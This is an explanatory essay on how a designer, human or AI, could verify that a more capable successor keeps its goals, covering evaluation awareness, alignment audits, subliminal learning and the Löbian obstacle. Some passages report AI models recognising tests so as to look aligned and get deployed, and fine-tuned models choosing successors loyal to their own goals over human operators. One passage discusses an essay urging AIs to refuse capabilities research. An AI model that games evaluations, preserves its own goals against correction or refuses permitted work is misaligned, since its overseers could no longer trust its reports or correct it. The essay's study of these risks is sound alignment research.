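# The cost of verifying that a more capable successor shares its designer's goals

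## What a designer must confirm, and what counts as cost

An agent that builds a system more capable than itself, or hands its work over to one, has a reason to check that the new system will pursue the same goals. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend. A company choosing its next model faces it, and AI systems will too if they come to build models on their own. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the problem to succession in a royal family. The agent choosing the successor holds all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor holds all of it in another, because it is so much more intelligent.

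Suppose an AI system manages a research programme on new antibiotics. It allocates laboratory time, reads the results and decides which compounds go to trial. It wants what its funders wanted when they set it up, which is drugs that work, tested in honest trials. It also has enough computing power to train a stronger model and let that model take over. The manager is the *designer*, the agent, AI or human, that builds or chooses the new system and wants its own goals to carry on. The stronger model is the *successor*, whether it replaces the manager or works for it as a delegate. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the successor is than whoever checks it. *Goal verification* means gathering evidence that the successor shares the designer's goals, until there is enough to justify deploying it.

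The example is a little ahead of practice. In *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, Anthropic said it did not yet have a system that could design and develop its own successor unaided, though its Claude models by then wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. AI systems already do parts of the job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that carry out the later training of other AI systems to correct known faults. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch where this might lead. Agent N helps people to assess Agent N+1, which, if it passes, helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that the gap between successive agents stays small enough for each to assess the next. Anthropic worries that in such a chain the rare misalignment of today's models could compound as models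 build their successors.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

The manager can't check the successor by working out in advance what it would do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why using Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so in building it they gave up the ability to foresee what it would play.

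The programmers could still expect Deep Blue to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference wiki, illustrates this odd state of knowledge with an imaginary rival called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one whose merits you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

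Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* is named for the reasoning a designer needs here, which is approving another agent's design on more abstract grounds without knowing its exact future actions. Deep Blue's programmers had such grounds because they knew how the program searched through possible games. *Embedded Agency* gives an everyday example, a driver who plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to a future self.

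The principle does not hold in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where a person can already know the best play and no machine can be unpredictably better. A reader of the Arbital page also objected that one could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper, only absurdly slowly. That seems right, and it means prediction is possible but very slow. Prediction is easier for the manager, which can run the successor on any situation it likes and watch, but it cannot run every situation that will come up. And when it sees a surprising action, it does not know what the system is trying to do, as the chess programmers did. A surprising choice of compound might serve the programme better than the manager's own choice would, or it might serve some other goal.

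### Goals that can be copied and goals that cannot

Deep Blue's programmers knew what it was trying to do because people had written down how it should score a position. A designer can copy an explicit function of this kind into a successor and compare the two versions line by line. Even an exact copy leaves some doubt, because a formula for "patients cured" refers to items in some model of the world, and a successor's better model may contain nothing that matches the old terms. *Embedded Agency* calls this an ontological crisis and lists it among its open problems.

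A modern AI model has no such text. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model performs well, and whatever goal it ends up with is a by-product. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives that can differ. The base objective is what training rewards. The mesa-objective is what the trained system itself uses to choose between possible outputs, if it works by searching for good ones, and it is whatever happened to produce good performance in training. The behavioural objective is what an ideal observer would infer from the system's conduct. A designer worried about a successor's goals wants to know the mesa-objective, but has direct access only to the reward it chose and the conduct it observes.

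Determining a network's learned goal from its weights is hard even in a toy model. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analyzed a network of 3.5 million parameters that an earlier team had trained to walk through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seems to have had at least two goals and switched between them depending on context.

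About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activity tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Yet moving the real cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 channels did, so those channels did not fully explain how the network sought cheese. The network was also tiny by current standards, and its makers knew in advance what goals to look for.

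The manager of the antibiotics programme is probably a trained network too. If so, it cannot write out its own goal in full, so it has nothing exact to compare the successor's goal with.

### Sharing a goal and behaving well under test

Because the weights are so hard to read, a designer will rely on watching what the successor does. Good behaviour can mislead, however, because different goals can happen to produce the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn exactly the same reward there, so a designer can distinguish the two goals only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Likewise, a successor that aims to find effective drugs and one that aims for high scores on the programme's standard assay will choose the same compounds as long as the assay is sound.

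A successor with different goals may also behave well in a test because doing so gets it deployed, and recognising the test would help it do this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve language models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked them to say which were which. The score is roughly how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Because the researchers prompted the models to make this judgement, the result shows what models can notice when asked, but not whether they make the judgement unprompted or act on it. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model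 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

Bad behaviour is ambiguous as well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. They had a language model move through small grid mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its path alone does not show whether it was pursuing the key as a goal or was just confused, and in their view there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

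### Three ways to check

Proof is the most demanding method. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says it requires three things: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within that model. The manager would have to write "honest trials" as a formula and model laboratories, patients and regulators well enough for the formula to mean something. The resulting guarantee would hold for every input the model covers, and the manager would not need to know the successor's motives if the specification ruled out everything harmful. Trusting the proofs of a successor that reasons as its designer does also raises a purely logical difficulty, the Löbian obstacle.

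Inspection, which researchers call *white-box* checking, means looking inside the successor. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read some fact, such as the location of a target or the next planned step, from the network's internal activity. The designer can then compare what the successor represents with what it does, or alter the activity and see whether its behaviour changes, as the maze researchers did. An *alignment audit*, a systematic search for hidden goals in a trained model, may use these tools alongside others. To test how well audits work, researchers plant the hidden behaviour themselves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in 56 language models for *AuditBench*.

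Behavioural testing is a *black-box* check, meaning that it uses only inputs and outputs. The manager would give the successor mock trials to run, with chances to falsify a result, and look at what it did. Any conclusion depends on the tests resembling the real work. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. Other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the car's record would then come from road conditions that no longer exist. Someone must also be able to judge the outputs, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to become harder as agents produce more complex work.

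### Counting the cost

Whichever method the designer uses, the cost has several parts:

- Compute, for running tests, training probes or searching for proofs.
- Labour, human or AI, a good deal of which goes into deciding what an ambiguous result means.
- Delay. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts days, and that observing them reliably can take many long runs. Meanwhile the successor sits idle.
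- Capability given up to make the successor checkable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls one form of this a monitorability tax: a smaller model that reasons at greater length in writing can come close to a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute for each answer.
- Good successors wrongly rejected, with the training they took and the drugs they would have found.
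- Bad successors wrongly accepted, which is the harm that the check was there to prevent.

These costs are awkward to add up because they come in different units. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development effort and time to deployment, and suggests converting lost performance into compute. If an aligned model must answer twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, the tax is 100%. Such percentages need a stated base. In the essay's example, alignment research takes 1% of what it costs to develop a new system, so a 1,000% tax on that research brings the total to only 11%. These taxes include the work of making a system aligned. Verification cost is narrower, though the two are hard to separate when a successor fails a check and is sent back for more training.

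Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* measures a related cost, the effort needed to keep a line of AI-built successors trustworthy, as a share of research effort or as months of lead over outside dangers. It notes that a developer can always reduce this cost by accepting more risk, so a cost figure means little unless the remaining risk is stated too. The essay includes both in its guess that, with a good start, a lead of perhaps one month gives a better than 90% chance that the AIs manage the risks. The guess assumes that somebody has already dealt with AIs that scheme against their developers.

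As an invented example, suppose the manager could train 1,000 candidate successors, of which 100 have the wrong goal, and its check catches 80 of those 100 while wrongly rejecting 45 of the 900 good ones. Then 875 pass, 20 of them bad, so any one that passes has about a 2.3% chance of being bad. To get that risk below 1%, the manager must do enough extra testing that no more than 8 bad ones pass. A second check with the same error rates would cut the risk to about 0.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but would not reduce it if it missed the same 20. Bowkis and colleagues regard such correlation as a central danger when AI systems assess other AI systems, since the assessors may share weights, training data and methods. Risk also accumulates over generations, so at 2.3% per handover, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong is about 21%.

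The evidence must therefore show how verification cost changes as the capability gap widens, with the remaining risk held fixed. Risk must be held fixed because a designer that spends the same on every generation while its checks catch less is accepting more risk each time, which is also a cost. The evidence must also show how the cost of verification compares with that of building the strongest successor and deploying it unchecked. For a *goal-preserving designer*, which will not deploy a successor unless it expects its goals to survive, skipping the check in the invented case would raise the risk from 2.3% to 10%. Whether the saving is worth that depends on how much damage a successor with the wrong goal could do. An *indifferent designer* gains from any powerful successor, whatever that successor values, so it can skip the check and keep the whole saving, which gives it an advantage over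 more careful rivals.

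## Arguments from the human case: is the check easier for an AI designer?

Human developers can't yet reliably give a trained model the goals they want, or confirm which goals it has. An AI building something smarter than itself would seem to have the same problem. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short forum post, argues that an AI about as intelligent as a person would see that an improved version might not share its goals, and would refuse to improve itself without a guarantee that they matched. The post concludes that if it is much easier to build a capable agent than to align one, an AI with the wrong goals is unlikely to make itself rapidly smarter.

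The economist Joshua Gans had already formally modelled a version of this. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips and finds conditions under which it refrains from creating a more powerful system, because the AI would then face the control problem that people face with AI. The law professor Peter Salib objects that the model relies on two strong assumptions: that the AI can improve only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it cannot solve alignment. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he tries to reach a similar conclusion without them.

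His premises are the usual ones in arguments that AI endangers people: any goal can go with any level of ability, almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and alignment is hard. None of these premises is specific to humans, so if they show that a smarter AI with different goals threatens its human makers, they also show that it threatens an AI that made it.

### Bending paperclips and casting them

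Suppose a paperclip-making system, AI1, could build a stronger one, AI2. AI1 can copy into AI2 its own objective function, the formula its programmers used to score it in training. But if that formula counts only the clips made by the system being scored, AI2 will get no credit for AI1's clips, and AI1 will have to compete with a stronger system for the same metal. A formula that counted every paperclip in the world would avoid this, but Salib thinks it would be useless for training, since a model would earn the reward whatever it did.

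This step seems weaker than the rest of his argument. Rewarding a model for its own actions need not give it a goal that depends on who acts. The manager of the antibiotics programme was rewarded for its own decisions, but it could still have come to care about good drugs, whoever finds them.

AI1 could also tie both systems to a single stored objective function with one shared score, so that neither could score well without the other. Salib answers that AI1 may not care about the function. In training, it earned rewards for bending metal into clips, and it may have come to value bending for its own sake. AI2, trained on the same function, might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement by the programmers' formula but a disaster for AI1, because it would divert metal from bending.

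Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest required a key, only opening chests earned a reward, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put the AI somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib expects such errors to be normal in capable systems because many goals earn the same reward in training, and a concrete one like collecting keys is easier to plan around than an abstract one. Developers also discard models that openly pursue the score itself, for example by exploiting a bug, so the models they keep are more likely to be pursuing something else.

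A readable objective function helps AI1 little, because to pass on what it really values, it would have to find its love of bending among its weights, which no one can yet do. That seems right, but it shows only that one shortcut fails, and the whole check could still be easier for an AI than for a person. The symmetry argument also leaves out any AI that really does pursue an explicit formula, since it could simply copy the formula, so the argument is weakest for AIs with the simplest goals.

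### Why Salib expects a pause near human level

Salib argues that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved system with its present goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
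| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should come first. To see the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs that knowledge and advanced machine learning skills. Alignment is harder still, because apparently few of the possible capable systems have the right goals. People fit this pattern. Most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can advance the state of the art, and none has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4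 could explain the risk that one AI poses to another but was not very good at machine learning research.

Salib argues that if alignment is easier than improving AI, people will probably solve it soon too, because they can already improve AI. The high ratings for the last two orders would then overstate the danger. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI may have resources that its makers lack, and a machine slightly smarter than people might be able to solve a problem that is just beyond them.

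He uses the third order to predict that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human level, provided that the AIs have a say. They will see the danger and be unable to remove it. He adds that they might agree among themselves not to race.

A sensible designer would compare the risk of building a successor with what it can achieve by staying as it is, whereas the prediction assumes that an AI which sees the risk will decline to take it. Suppose the antibiotics manager would find 10 more drugs on its own, a successor with the right goals would find 100, and one with the wrong goals would find none. The manager should build the successor if the chance that it has the right goals is above 10%. If a bad successor would also falsify trials and do harm equal to losing 500 drugs, the chance has to be above 85%. A manager that expects its owners to replace it next month has less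 to lose by building a successor. Salib's pause therefore depends on designers that expect a bad successor to be very harmful and have a tolerable future without a successor.

### Models that help to build their successors

By 2026 the three abilities were arriving more or less in Salib's preferred order. Models could explain the risk first, they now do a growing share of AI research, and alignment is still unsolved. But the pause has not happened. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, and told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that he expected the trend to speed up if anything. Anthropic did delay training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026),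 but people made that decision, not the models.

This suggests that the condition on Salib's prediction, that the AIs have a say, may not hold when it matters, though it doesn't refute the prediction itself. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a forum essay addressed partly to future AI systems, urges them to do roughly what he predicts. It concedes that a company whose model refuses can punish the refusal or try again until it gets a model that complies.

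It is also unclear whether current models have goals of their own that they would want a successor to keep. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model must choose between making its successor adopt the developers' goals and making it loyal to the model's own. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with scenarios of this kind. They trained copies of five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to describe themselves in different ways. One copy of each model learned that "I" means its weights, and others learned that it means the model family, a single running process, the model's goal or its preferences. Each training set had 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to remove any statement of what the model wanted.

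They then told each model that it had developed a far more capable successor with no objectives yet, and asked how to configure it. The original models chose a successor that follows the human operator 96% of the time. The copies that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41–46% of the time. These copies chose about as often to train the successor as their own continuation. When the models could change the mix of the successor's training data, 67–88% of answers gave half of it to the model's own kind of self-description.

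So a small amount of training, with no instruction to preserve anything, can move a model some way towards being a goal-preserving designer. But the disposition is inconsistent. The copies that identified with their goal were only 8 percentage points more likely than the originals to reject a plan to replace it. The wording of the choice also seems to matter a great deal, because the originals had readily given the successor to the operator, yet when asked whether it should have their own preferences or different ones, they chose their own 98% of the time.

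The experiment has other limits. The models picked from a list of options in an imagined situation and did not build anything. Hao and Ho also note that they trained each variant only once. More importantly for verification cost, the scenarios stipulated that whatever the model chose would be installed, so the models never had to find out whether a successor had really acquired the goal. Salib thinks that step would stop them.

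Fear of replacement, the other motive for refusing, may be weakening. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, though she suspects this is an unhealthy adaptation rather than real acceptance.

### Ways to improve that need less checking

An AI could avoid much of the problem by improving in ways that don't change its goals. The simplest is to copy itself. An exact copy has the same weights, which the designer can confirm with little effort by comparing files. Copying doesn't make any individual more capable, so a problem that defeats one copy may defeat a thousand, but many copies can still accomplish a lot together. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay that argues against near-certain AI catastrophe, imagines 10,000 emulations of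 the best researchers working at ten times human speed, and estimates that in a few months they would do far more alignment research than the field has done so far. A footnote acknowledges that research that must be done in sequence might not speed up as much.

Identical weights do not quite guarantee identical goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an agent's goals as a product of its training, its instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, so two copies doing different jobs in the antibiotics programme could pursue different goals. Salib adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways none of their members wants, and that copies with self-referring goals would compete. The designer could limit these differences by giving copies short tasks and deleting them afterwards. It would then have to check how it organises the copies, which is a more familiar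 problem than identifying a new network's goals.

Faster hardware also leaves the weights unchanged and saves nearly as much checking. It adds no new skills, but it still allows longer thought and quicker work. Salib calls this a limited and low-risk form of improvement, but notes that an AI acting on its own might need to build something like a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Renting more processors would be easier. He also suggests that extreme speed could change what a system values, because a human mind running thousands of times faster would find ordinary conversation and physical work unbearably slow. That seems a real worry for very large speed-ups, but hardly for a manager that runs twice as fast.

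An AI that inspected its own weights could attempt larger changes, since it could look for its goal before and after each one and would not have to give up any capability in advance. But it would not know which weights produce its goal just from having that goal, just as a person with a preference does not know which neurons produce it. The AI would need the same probes and edits that the maze researchers used. It can also copy itself, alter the copies and watch the results, which no person can do with their own brain. This makes self-improvement easier for AIs than for people, but human researchers can do the same with a model they own, so it does not make the check much easier for an AI than for the company that built it.

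*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests a further advantage, that AIs may find other AIs' minds easier to interpret because they "think" in the same language. If so, inspection would be easier for an AI designer than for people, but the essay presents this as a possibility and includes no measurements.

A reader of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests a related shortcut. When the designer appears, the best available methods are the ones that produced it and its goals, so running them again with small changes should produce something similar. This would save some checking, though nobody knows how much, and it limits the designer to gains that the old method can deliver. Salib's casting example shows how the shortcut could fail, because the same training signal there produces a different goal.

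The most popular reply is to improve in small steps, as in the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, so that the effort available for checking grows with the systems being checked. The essay on catastrophe describes how an agent that can do 12-month research tasks might train one for 24-month tasks. Many copies of the weaker agent could score one run by the stronger agent. Or the weaker agent could ask forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers, which would let it grade work it could not do itself.

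Small steps make each check easier but require more of them. If the effort of a check rises with the square of the capability gap, a single leap of ten arbitrary units takes 100 units of effort, while ten steps of one unit take 10 in total. If effort rises only in proportion to the gap, both routes take 10 and the small steps save nothing. The designer must also be stricter at each step, because risk accumulates. To keep the total risk below about 1% over ten handovers, each one has to carry a risk of about 0.1%. Small steps mostly delay the gain in capability, since the designer still hopes to reach the same level in the end.

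A commenter on the essay objected that the method is circular. An automatic check can detect whether a model cheated on a programming task by changing the tests, but no comparable check can tell whether a proposed change to an AI will make it more likely to follow instructions or better at escaping oversight. The author replied that humans need to check only the first system in the chain, and that this system need not be much smarter than people. That reduces the problem, but a first system that follows instructions on one-year projects may still pass on a flaw that neither it nor its human checkers can detect.

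### Traits that pass between models

Salib found it hard to think of a mechanism that would reliably align a powerful AI with whatever values its maker holds. A year later, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect that looks a little like one, known as *subliminal learning*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. They then train a student, the same base model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

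If a designer's goals passed to its successor in this way, the designer could perhaps skip some of the check. The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a very small set of extra weights, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. LoRA's "rank" sets how much freedom the extra weights have.

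Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded from similar results that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because other ways of restraining the training also strengthen the effect, as does adding more distinct examples. They say that training all the weights can transmit the preference too, but needs orders of magnitude more data than training a low-rank student. Feng and colleagues' evidence on this point seems stronger, since they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

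The inherited trait can still be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with the model's default standing instruction in place. In their best setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that instruction but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A designer that tested its successor with the instruction could badly misjudge how it would behave without it.

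The effect is weakest when the successor starts from a new base model, as a more capable one often will. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated families of models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an untrained one. But a different base model does not reliably prevent transfer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was another model, such as GPT, and trained a Gemma student on its output after removing all the names. All five identities tested became the student's top-ranked answer, although preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly.

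The student doesn't always get the teacher's exact trait, either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers with favourite colours, and the students of the crimson and vermilion teachers gained more preference for plain red than for their teacher's colour. A similar shift from favouring drugs that work to favouring drugs that pass the trial would be harmful.

A favourite animal is also much simpler than a goal, and none of these experiments shows a complex goal being transmitted intact. For now, subliminal learning looks more like another source of unseen change than an easy way to pass on goals. It transmits whatever traits the teacher has, including any that the designer does not know about or would not want to pass on, and reading the data is a poor way to catch them. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and an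 AI judge, told which preference to look for, removes every answer that hints at it. The preference is still transmitted, though later work found that readers can often spot traces of it in the remaining answers.

A designer can transmit traits without writing any training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits pass from a judge model to a student through the scores the judge gives the student's answers, mainly when both are the same model. Other judges with the same trait, including a larger one from the student's family, had trait-driven preferences almost unrelated to those of the student's own model, with correlations of at most 0.12. This is also slight evidence against the hope that AIs share a language in which a designer could easily read its successor's goals.

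## Logic: can an agent prove that its successor keeps its goals?

Salib's AI1 hesitated because it could not be sure what AI2 would value. The strictest assurance it could ask for is a mathematical proof, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They found that checking a successor is hard even for an idealised agent that has an explicit goal, writes its successor's code itself and never acts without a proof. Such an agent does not have to read goals out of trained weights.

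A property *tiles* if agents that have it approve of successors that also have it, so it repeats from each agent to the next like tiles across a floor. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes an easier version of the problem, in which an agent must trust its own future self, from a harder one, in which the successor is also more intelligent.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose the manager of the antibiotics programme reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. T might be Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, plus some axioms about laboratories. Let G be the statement that every trial the programme ever runs is honest. The manager takes an action b only after it finds a proof in T of b → G, the statement that if it does b, then G holds.

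The manager now considers building a successor that uses the same T and the same rule but finds proofs a thousand times faster. Under the rule, the manager must first prove that building the successor leads to G. It can't foresee the successor's actions, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, so the proof has to rest on more abstract grounds. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a condition on any useful tiling theorem, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call it the *Vingean principle* in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

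The manager has such grounds, since it knows the rule in the successor's code. It can try to argue as follows:

1. Whatever action b the successor takes, it will first have found a proof in T of b → G.
2. So T proves b → G.
3. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
4. The successor does b, so G holds.

The manager has to prove the third step inside T for every b the successor might choose, without having seen the successor's proofs. This requires a proof in T that T can be trusted.

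### Löb's theorem

A number can encode a proof, so a system that describes numbers can also describe its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement "φ has a proof in T", and T ⊢ φ for the fact that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. A proof in T that the hypothesis is true if it is provable would yield a proof of the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

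The derivation is short. It uses three facts about provability: if T proves something, T also proves that it is provable (necessitation); if A → B and A are both provable, so is B (distribution); and if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable (known as axiom 4). It also uses a self-referring sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

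1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by axiom 4.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. ψ, because line 6 is exactly what ψ is equivalent to.
8. □ψ, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

With b → G in place of φ, if the manager could prove its third step for every b, T would prove b → G for every b, including the action of falsifying all the trials. The manager's rule would then permit any action. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Putting a contradiction in place of φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a system which proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

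The manager can get past this obstacle once by reasoning in a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. In that system it can prove the third step about a successor that reasons in plain T. But that successor then faces the same obstacle, so it can approve only a successor that uses something weaker than T. A designer that wants ten handovers must start with ten layers of such axioms, and each generation uses one up. Stacking infinitely many layers doesn't help, because any descent through them still ends after finitely many steps. Another problem is that each successor, though faster than its parent, can never prove some statements that its parent could.

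### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can use a proof to justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power set at the start. It calls them clever but nonstandard in flavour. So the obstacle does not strictly rule out an endless line of successors, but an agent has to adopt some odd axioms to create one.

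The same paper considers letting the second agent think but not act. The designer then only has to approve particular judgements as they come, instead of affirming in advance every judgement the successor will ever make. The manager could have its fast successor search for proofs and check each proof itself before acting on it. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one, so the manager keeps much of the benefit of the successor's speed. But the manager still has to check every decision, so the successor can never replace it.

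Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief contain all three of the rules in the derivation above and become inconsistent if they allow self-referring sentences. A logic of knowledge has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true (□φ → φ for every φ), so every statement follows by Löb's theorem. In a logic of belief, the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction is enough to make it inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this. Any replacement has to restrict either the self-referring sentences or one of the rules, so an agent that uses it loses some seemingly obvious inference about its own beliefs.

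*Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a forum post, tries a smaller repair on a toy problem. It starts with a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, then uses a tweak to restore the program's trust in itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor with a new structure, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period instead of certainty.

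### When the successor could be any program

So far the designer has known its successor's rule. A designer that has to judge whatever program a training run produces faces another limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model the check as a program V that reads the present agent and a candidate and always stops with a verdict. They require V to accept a candidate if and only if it improves on the present agent.

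No program meets both demands. For any V, there is a candidate that runs V on its own code, then performs badly if V accepts it and well if V rejects it, so V is wrong either way. The argument works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program can score higher than another. It therefore applies to whether a successor keeps the designer's goals, as far as this shows in behaviour. It also applies to a check that uses random bits and errs at most a third of the time, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of bits and take the majority verdict. Asking only for one good candidate from a list doesn't help either, if the list can be built to depend on the search.

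The theorem guarantees that for each check there is a candidate it fails to judge correctly, but not that training would produce one, although Moser and colleagues see such candidates as the formal counterpart of systems that game their evaluators. A cautious designer can also keep the first guarantee by rejecting every candidate it cannot prove good, but it will then wrongly reject some good successors, possibly all of them.

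The agent can also compare candidates over a limited number of steps. Running each of 1,000 candidates for at most a million steps takes at most a billion steps, and comparing their results gives a definite answer. The guarantee then applies only to this bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. The manager would face such a chain if each successor did slightly better than the last during a month of mock trials but slightly worse from the second month on.

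### From proof to probability

Most designers have to act on evidence that falls short of proof, which may help them because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013. The theorem's derivation breaks if □φ is read as "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 99%". An agent that is 99% sure of A → B and 99% sure of A is only guaranteed to be 98% sure of B, so the distribution rule fails. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents trust their successors.

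Showing this requires probabilities for statements about computations that nobody has finished. Standard probability theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. A logically omniscient manager that had its successor's code and a full description of a situation could deduce what the successor would do, and the Vingean principle would have no point.

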